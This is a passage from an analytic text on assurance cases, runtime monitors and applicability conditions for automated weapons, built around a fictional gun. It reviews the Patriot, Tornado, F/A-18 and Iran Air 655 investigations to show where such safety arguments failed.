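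The tank proof supports a much stronger conclusion about a single run than the fictional gun's case does. The proof covers every run of the tank model, so showing that one real run fits the model settles whether that run was safe. The gun's case only limits the rate of failures, so some can still occur.

Several assumptions remain even for the tank:

- The proof concerns the right property. A tank that never overflows may still contain dirty water.
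- The sensor readings are accurate, or their errors stay within the limits in the model.
- Between readings, and until the next command, the real tank departs from the model by no more than a known amount.
- The checks happen often enough, the monitor's own software works, and the fallback acts in time.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to imprecise sensors and actuators. In its example, two aircraft are at the same height, and one can fly straight or circle to avoid the other. In the model, the other aircraft is assumed to fly straight at constant speed, so the proof would no longer apply if that aircraft turned.

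They also proved under what conditions a fallback can restore safety. A bad command is recoverable because the monitor can discard it before it reaches the actuators. A departure from the modelled physics is harder to handle because it can be detected only through its effects, yet their theorem requires the fallback to take over as soon as the departure begins. On the gun, a monitor can cancel a command to fire but can't recall a round, so every check has to finish before the first round is fired.

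ModelPlex could therefore support a claim that the gun never fires into the friendly corridor, since that depends on angles, positions and time. But it couldn't support a claim that the classifier is right, because no equation connects a track's speed and path to its owner's intentions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For a learned classifier, engineers can at least check whether each input resembles the training data. Inputs that don't are called "out-of-distribution". Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, while others measure the distance from known examples or build a separate statistical model of the training data. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models of this last kind, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

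In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network with more than two million parameters estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller steers. They added a separate probabilistic model that estimates the aircraft's true position from inputs including the camera image, the network's estimates and the output of a detector for unfamiliar images. When the detector flags an image, the model doesn't treat that image as evidence of the aircraft's position.

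They tested both in a flight simulator, under lighting and weather that neither had been exposed to during development. The aircraft was supposed to stay within 2 metres of the centreline. In the table, a false alarm means reporting a violation when there was none, and a miss means failing to report a real one.

| Test conditions | Network: false alarms | Network: misses | Added model: false alarms | Added model: misses |
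|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 17% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 13% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 0% | 99% | 20% | 1% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 0% | 80% | 2% | 20% |

The first three rows are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained only in clear weather. Under cloud at midday, the second network missed almost every violation. The added model caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms in one of five cases where the aircraft was where it should be. These figures describe the whole model, so they don't show how well the detector for unfamiliar images works by itself. The perfect scores in the first three rows also come from a simulator, and Asaadi and colleagues call their validation "admittedly not exhaustive".

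More recent designs are meant to reduce unnecessary fallbacks by letting the learned and trusted components share information. The earlier Neural Simplex did this for low-level control, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it to perception, where a system works out what is around it.

The less often the gun encounters unfamiliar tracks, the larger the share of its alarms that will be false. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar tracks and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and 10 tracks in 1,000 are unfamiliar. On average it will raise about 59 alarms per 1,000 tracks, and only 9 or 10 of them will be genuine.

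Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not settle whether the gun should fire, because a friendly seaplane missing from the training data and a new type of missile would both be unfamiliar. If the gun held its fire against everything unfamiliar, an enemy could defeat it with a new design. The classifier may also misidentify a friendly helicopter that looks entirely familiar, and the detector would not flag that error.

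### Arguments that change with live data

If a system can detect that a condition has failed, it can also report which part of its assurance case no longer holds. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which the argument and evidence change throughout the system's life. Asaadi and colleagues later divided the updating between people and machines. During a mission, the computer updates only the numbers. People read the written argument, so it makes sense to revise it between missions.

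On the taxiing aircraft, the number is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The added model calculates it for the present moment and for about two seconds ahead, in steps of a third of a second. In one test the probability was about 95 per cent. If the model calculates at least a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is too far from the centreline, the claim no longer holds, and the system can order the aircraft to slow down or stop. The engineers used their judgement to set the 30 per cent threshold, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

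*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method that automates more of the argument for software that changes its own settings. Before deployment, engineers verify the controller that makes the changes and write an assurance case with gaps for facts they can't yet know. After each change, the software fills the gaps with the results of its own analysis and stores that version of the case.

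One system used to test ENTRUST was an underwater vehicle with three sensors. Every 10 metres, it had to take at least 20 good measurements while its sensors used no more than 120 joules. In one simulated fault, the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. ENTRUST checked 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, discarded those that broke a requirement, and chose the best of those that remained. It switched on the first sensor, switched off the third and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. With its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements every 10 metres.

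If the software found no acceptable combination within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 30 experiments for each of four vehicle sizes, randomly varying energy use and priorities. The software found an acceptable combination whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did. Their other test system traded currencies using outside services, some of which became slower or less reliable during the experiments. Its fallback was to skip the trade.

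Both systems ran with simulated faults, and Calinescu and colleagues assumed that the requirements and the underlying equipment were correct. Checking all the options took up to about 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and 2 seconds for the trading system, and the time grew exponentially with system size. That delay is acceptable for a vehicle that can wait in the water, but it would use a quarter or more of a close-in gun's six seconds.

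Researchers also disagree about how much control the evaluation should have over the system. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for developing systems around their assurance cases, requires the automatic evaluation to report whether the case is still valid without taking control. The system may then use that report to return to a safe state. An error in the evaluation therefore can't move the equipment directly, but the report is useful during an attack only if something else acts on it in time. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that other recent frameworks use runtime monitors to detect departures from the assumptions made during design. Of these approaches, runtime monitoring comes closest to checking applicability conditions.

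### A case for one decision

Each version that ENTRUST stores is an argument for one decision, such as switching off the third sensor at a particular moment. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, suggest that the stored analysis can sometimes serve as that argument even if nobody writes it out. They call this an implicit safety case but concede that the term contradicts itself, since a safety case is supposed to be a documented argument.

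The type of change determines how much the stored data must prove. Diemert and Weber distinguish four types, and the table adds examples for the gun.

| Type | What makes the change safe | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It doesn't affect any safety function | Dimming the operator's screen |
| I | Engineers have shown every option to be safe throughout the operating envelope | Switching between two fully tested radar frequencies |
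| II | Engineers have shown each option to be safe under additional limits | Using a radar filter that they tested only in heavy rain |
| III | The system assesses new options itself, with some uncertainty | Retraining the classifier at sea and testing it in simulation |

For the first two types, the assurance case written before deployment is enough, provided the system applies only the options the case covers. With the rain filter, the gun would also have to store the filter's limits and the observations showing that it was raining. An investigator could then check whether the switch was justified at the time. With a retrained classifier, the stored simulation results would be the main evidence that the new version was safe.

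Diemert and Weber illustrate the idea with an imaginary water heater, so nobody has yet shown that investigators can reconstruct a real decision this way. The stored case also depends on the system's own sensors. If sea spray set off the gun's rain sensor, the record would contain an apparently sound argument for the wrong filter. The argument would also justify only the choice of filter, not the decision to fire at a particular track.

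The decision record for a shot would need to include the result of every applicability check at the moment of firing, along with its other contents.

### What the gun can check when it fires

The gun's 11 applicability conditions differ widely in how much the gun can find out about them by itself.

| Condition | What the gun can check | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and settings | Whether a digital fingerprint of its software and settings matches the approved one | Whether the approved version was sound |
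| 2. Radar and IFF equipment | Whether both pass a self-test | Faults that the self-test doesn't exercise |
| 3. IFF codes | Whether the codes are in date | Whether the fleet changed codes early |
| 4. Corridor | Whether the stored corridor is in date | Whether silent friendly aircraft are using it |
| 5. Automatic mode | The mode itself | Nothing important |
| 6. Range | The distance the radar measures | Errors in the radar |
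| 7. No IFF reply | Whether its receiver heard a reply | Why there was none |
| 8. Outside the corridor | The track's position against the stored corridor | Errors in either |
| 9. Sea state | How far the ship is rolling | The actual height of the waves |
| 10. Similar traffic | Whether the track looks unfamiliar and whether the recent mix has changed | Whether the overall error rate still holds |
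| 11. Crew | Whether a qualified person has logged in | Whether that person followed the procedure |

The gun could run most of these checks in a fraction of a second, and for conditions 1, 5 and 6 they are nearly enough to establish whether the condition holds. Condition 10 concerns a whole stream of traffic, so no check on a single track can confirm it.

Condition 7 can be met even when the gun is about to make a serious mistake. The gun can test its own half of an IFF exchange by interrogating a small transponder on the ship's mast. A correct reply shows that the gun's transmitter, codes and receiver work together, at least at short range.

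The gun can't test the transponder on board the other aircraft. Its receiver gets no reply from either a hostile drone or a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder, so the receiver's data can't be used to tell them apart. If 100 friendly aircraft appear for every hostile one, and 2 per cent of the friendly ones have a broken transponder, there will be two silent friendly aircraft for each silent hostile one, even if the gun's own equipment works perfectly.

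To address this problem, the gun's case assumes that silent friendly aircraft keep to the corridor. But if a helicopter with a broken transponder strays outside it, condition 4 fails and the gun cannot detect the failure, because the helicopter looks like any other silent track. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as a flight plan, a radio call or another ship that has followed the helicopter since take-off.

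### False alarms and the cost of a fallback

A pilot usually loses only a few seconds when the aircraft pulls up unnecessarily, but the designers of Auto GCAS still worked hard to avoid false alarms. They ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, or when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. The designers also measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act only when a crash would become unavoidable in less than 1.5 seconds. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

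That ranking is hard to copy on the gun, where interfering can itself do harm. Suppose a failed check switches the gun to semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode it stops 95 per cent of missiles, and in semi-automatic mode only 70 per cent. If the failure is genuine, the switch lowers the chance of firing on a non-hostile track from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Let q be the probability that the next track is hostile. If a missile hit and a wrong engagement do equal harm, the switch is worthwhile when:

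(1 − q) × 0.05 > q × 0.25

This holds when q is below one in six. The gun should therefore switch out of automatic mode on a routine patrol, where almost every track is harmless, but stay in it during an attack, where half the tracks may be missiles, even though a condition has failed. False alarms lower the threshold for q. If only one alarm in five is genuine and switching gains nothing in the other four, the threshold falls to about 1 in 26.

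All these numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how to compare the harms. But the designers have to compare them in advance, because the crew won't have time during an attack. A false alarm rate measured on quiet patrols is also a poor guide to the rate under attack, when false alarms may be more common. A ship that turns hard to avoid a missile rolls more, jamming can make a healthy radar look faulty, and an enemy who knows what triggers the fallback could trigger it deliberately.

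The designers also have to decide when the fallback ends. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return to normal as soon as the violation clears, from latched ones, which stay in the fallback until a separate release condition is met. An unlatched gun could change modes with every large wave, leaving the operator unsure whether it is waiting for approval, while a latched one could stay in semi-automatic mode long after the sea had calmed.

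Auto GCAS has an off switch and a second setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. A gun could have similar settings for patrol and attack, but each would be part of the gun's configuration and need its own evidence. If the crew can switch the monitor off, the assurance case also has to state which claims still apply without it.

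## What the Patriot investigations found

The investigators of three real Patriot failures had nothing like the fictional gun's numbered list of applicability conditions. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile, and in 2003 other batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Official bodies explained much of what went wrong, but none published a check of the battery against an assurance case. Any match between their findings and a list of applicability conditions is therefore an inference that the investigators did not make.

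### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected the nearby air base, never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

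Once the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes echoes only from a limited region, called the range gate, around that point. Detecting an object inside the gate confirms the track. If the gate is in the wrong place, the radar doesn't process the real missile's echoes and the battery has nothing to engage.

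The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the computer multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained in 1992 that the shortened value was too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million. The error in the calculated time therefore grew steadily:

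time error = running time / 2^20

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, this comes to 0.3433 seconds. GAO listed the resulting shifts in the range gate.

| Hours running | Time error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

Officials from the Army's Patriot project office told GAO that the system loses track of a Scud when its range gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more. Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, so a battery would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances given for the shift are less certain than the times, because they imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the speed GAO gives for a Scud.

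Skeel saw that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since start-up. If both pulse times have the same error, subtracting one from the other removes it.

The error stopped cancelling when programmers tried to make the software more accurate. They had added a better routine for converting clock time to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. For two pulses exactly one second apart, 100 hours after start-up, the old conversion makes both times 0.3433 seconds too early, so the difference is still one second to within about a millionth. If the program uses the new conversion for only the later pulse, the difference becomes 1.3433 seconds. The computer then calculates that the Scud has travelled about a third farther than it has.

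A regression test on a freshly started computer would have missed the error, because it was almost zero at that point. Even 3,000 successful trials of that kind would have given no evidence about how the system would perform in its 21st hour of continuous running.

### "Very long run times"

Patriot's designers expected a battery to move often and run for only a few hours in each place. They designed it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

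Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the project office received the recordings that revealed the shift.

Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate a limit, although the shift was proportional to running time and the calculation takes one line. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected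 software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The applicability condition that failed was that the battery had been running for less than 20 hours. It is unclear whether anyone had written this condition down beforehand. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that GAO does not say whether the system's requirements ever included a time limit. If they did, Alpha Battery was operating outside its envelope; if they didn't, the claim that Patriot could track its targets never had adequate support for long runs. These are two of the four findings an investigator can reach about a harmful event, and they place responsibility on different people.

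Ladkin also asked which design choice was to blame, counting as a cause anything without which the failure would not have happened. The computer measured time from start-up and stored that time imprecisely. In his analysis, getting either choice right would have prevented the failure, so causal reasoning alone cannot show which was more to blame.

GAO could still reach a firm conclusion about this one event. Its staff interviewed officials, reviewed the Army's analyses and inspected the program down to individual machine instructions. The clock error is deterministic, so the only other fact they needed from that day was how long the Patriot battery had been running.

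Nobody can establish whether the 28 soldiers would have survived if the clock had been accurate. The clock error explains why the battery didn't fire, but Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

### Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile destroyed the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's crew mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and would have threatened the battery.

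*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which examined the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and the board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

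The symbol was weaker evidence than it appeared because the computer's criteria were very broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to match them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

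The lack of an IFF response had at least one cause in the aircraft, but the battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before engine start, and a British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado, ZG710, answered any query during the whole mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

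If that failure disabled the whole IFF system, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would have changed nothing. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more probable. That is reasonable in general, but whether the missing codes affected this shot depends on how the Tornado's equipment failed, which the board recommended researching further.

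The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Several of the gun's applicability conditions have close equivalents for Patriot. The table adds two conditions, one on the classification criteria and one on the communications, that Patriot needed and the gun's list lacks.

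| Inferred condition | What the board found | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery's IFF equipment works | The Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout | Yes, for Mode 4 |
| The battery holds the current codes | Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes | No |
| Friendly aircraft without IFF follow a safe procedure | A procedure existed, but the Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed | No |
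| The classification criteria suit the local threat | They covered missiles from around the world | No |
| The battery has its normal links to headquarters | The equipment had not arrived | No |
| The crew has the required training and follows the rules | The crew were fully trained and complied, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms | Yes, though the standard itself was weak |

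The condition on safe procedures corresponds to the gun's friendly corridor. It failed, and is hard to monitor, because a pilot can take special precautions for a broken transponder only after noticing that it is broken. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) carried an early report that the Tornado had missed a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that whoever wrote the routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

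US Central Command, which ran the war, also cleared the crew of negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The RAF board listed the transponder as only one of eight groups of contributory factors. Another was the rules of engagement, which the board considered too weak to stop a crew from misidentifying and firing on a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore follow every rule and still destroy a friendly aircraft, and an audit that checked only compliance would have found nothing wrong.

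The sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. The board gives about one minute, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference affects how the crew should be judged, because a minute might have been long enough to call headquarters through the neighbouring battery, while ten seconds almost certainly was not.

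### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports had made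 everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Hawley writes that investigators later attributed a false missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added little to the first.

The published accounts differ on whether the command centre gave an order to fire. In the Post's account, it ordered the crews to launch two missiles. In Hawley's, the tactical director at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the crews should prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire.

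They also differ on what the system got wrong. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley believes that the track did not correspond to any real object. In his account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been, and found the F/A-18 instead. The fictional gun's top claim, which limits how often the gun misclassifies harmless objects, would cover the error that Central Command described. It would not cover the one Hawley described, because a false track is not an object. To cover that error, an assurance case would need separate claims about false tracks and about what an interceptor may attack when its original target isn't there.

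If Hawley is right, two applicability conditions failed, because the radar picture contained interference and the person giving orders did not have the system's current mode in mind. The standby procedure was also at most 11 days old. It was meant to have a person assess the radar information before any launch, but it depended on everyone understanding "ready" in the same way.

Central Command's summary did not explain the cause of the misidentification, and the boards of inquiry's reports are classified. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

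### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley, writing for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the fratricide rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which the Army considered unacceptable. With so few engagements, this rate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent if the engagements were independent.

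The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the same two losses with the number of times Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so there were millions of possible observations.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of engagements that were wrong | 2 of 11 | 18% |
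| Wrong engagements per coalition sortie | 2 of 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Wrong engagements per possible observation | 2 of at least 1 million | At most 1 in 500,000 |

All three results describe the same war. The 18 per cent is the most useful to a crew deciding how much to trust a recommendation to fire, because it counts only occasions when Patriot fired. The other two are closer to the kind of rate in the gun's assurance case. At the gun's limit of 1 in 1,000, a million harmless tracks would produce about 1,000 wrong engagements. The comparison is rough, because a battery might observe the same aircraft many times and the gun's limit applies only to tracks that give no IFF reply. Even so, Patriot could have met a much stricter limit per track and still have had a record that its own commanders would not accept. As in the base-rate calculation for the gun, this is because friendly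 traffic far outnumbered threats, with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

None of these rates includes near misses. Government Executive reported that a crew left their Patriot battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and it misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it. The pilot fired on the battery first, and nobody was hurt. The incident does not count towards the 18 per cent because the battery never fired.

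Patriot's record was much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes, for which other sensors had provided enough data to confirm them, and one probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes all nine as successful interceptions. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. It recommended giving operators more control.

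The board also wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", so no one can confidently call the 2003 losses residual failures. For the Tornado, several inferred conditions clearly failed, so a general claim resting on them would not have covered the shot. This does not establish which of those failures, if corrected, would have saved the aircraft.

### Weaknesses the Army already knew about

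Much of what went wrong in 2003 had already appeared in tests and exercises. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained after the war said electronic identification had shown "low reliability" and too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises in the region. Some transponders had jammed because too many systems were querying them at once. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4's poor performance was no surprise after many training exercises, and it remained puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

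Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the findings were not included in operator training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test checked whether they could. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The briefing added that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened their skills in tracking aircraft.

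In an assurance case, the test results would be a defeater for any claim that Patriot reliably distinguishes aircraft from missiles. The assumption about operators would be the reply, with no evidence to support it. This supports the finding that such a claim never had adequate support. The inference is weaker for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado, because the published descriptions of the tests don't show whether they revealed false tracks caused by interference.

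Hawley warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his own account, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. A warning of this kind can only predict a type of accident, so an investigator could not have learned from it that ZG710's transponder had failed or that the battery lacked its Mode 1 codes.

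The Army has since changed Patriot's software, communications and training, so the 18 per cent applies to a configuration that no longer exists. In 2006 soldiers tested Post Deployment Build 6, a software version written partly to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team observed the test and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's own evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the new version. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly omitted these problems.

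## What investigations of three other shootdowns found

The Patriot investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly why a battery had fired. Reviewers of three other shootdowns had very different amounts of evidence. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's computers recorded the airliner's track second by second. When an Iranian launcher destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 in 2020, Canada investigated without access to the launcher or its crew. After the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets in 2024, the Navy could examine its own ship and people, but redacted much of its published report.

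### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served military aircraft. The flight was 27 minutes late. The ship's Aegis radar detected it 47 nautical miles away and approaching. About seven minutes later the captain turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

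Aegis had recorded its tracks and many of the operators' actions on magnetic tape, and a courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could therefore compare the system's data with what the crew believed. He reported large differences in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew's figures below come from a report the ship sent later that day.

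| | Aegis recordings at launch | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Mode III code, for civil and military aircraft | 6760 | 6675 |
| Mode II code, for military aircraft | None | 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

Other evidence supported the tapes. Witnesses on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civil code. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

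The crew's version reached the public first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. But according to the tapes, the airliner was climbing at about 440 miles per hour inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, a little over 3 nautical miles from its centre.

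The recordings also show where some of the wrong numbers came from. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had remembered a real reading from the wrong moment.

The Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator responsible for identification selected the airliner's track just after take-off and queried it with a separate IFF device. That device accepted replies only from a chosen area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it in place for almost 90 seconds, so the device kept accepting replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from the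 ground there could have reached the device. The operator saw the code 1100 and announced a possible F-14.

Another check then failed when the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule and the sailor reported that none was listed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this failure partly to the darkness in the combat information centre, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

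This kind of mistake could happen even if all 11 of the fictional gun's applicability conditions were met. They cover whether the codes are current, whether the equipment works and whether a track has replied, but not whether the reply came from the aircraft on the screen. An assurance case that relies on IFF needs a side claim that it did, supported by evidence from crowded airfields as well as open sea.

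### What the tapes could not settle

The captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who passed on tactical information began reporting that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the sailor might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his display. Since the range was falling while the altitude rose, either mistake would have made the airliner seem to be descending.

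Fogarty also asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to consider the effects of combat stress. They raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The tapes are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

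Analysts could reconstruct the actions of many operators from the recordings, but could not extract the data from the displays used by the captain, his main adviser on air defence and the tactical action officer. The large screens in front of them could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty had to rely largely on testimony to establish what those three people knew.

Even a perfect recording would not have shown what the captain would have done with correct information, and Fogarty, Crist and Crowe did not all agree about this although they had the same recordings. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's command system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed because he thought an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was closing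 on the ship and did not answer warnings would have looked dangerous even while climbing.

The captain of the *Sides* judged the airliner harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. His judgment is an imperfect comparison because the airliner was flying almost straight at the *Vincennes*.

Fogarty found that no maintenance problem in Aegis had contributed to the shootdown and that the system had "functioned as designed". Crowe added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. A claim that Aegis tracks aircraft accurately would therefore have been true of this airliner but would not have protected it.

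The weakness was in how the crew had to use that accurate information. Fogarty wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean. In the Gulf, an aircraft could leave a shared airfield and come within range in minutes. He recommended making the IFF device follow the selected track, considering altitude displays on the large screens, and training crews against drones that imitate airliners. He found no equipment failure, but his recommendations imply that the design and training were part of the problem.

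Experience could also mislead a crew about the traffic. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. Yet Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in the week ending 13 July. The aircraft that ships chose to challenge were a poor sample of the traffic, so a crew that judged a new track by past challenges would greatly underestimate the chance that it was an airliner.

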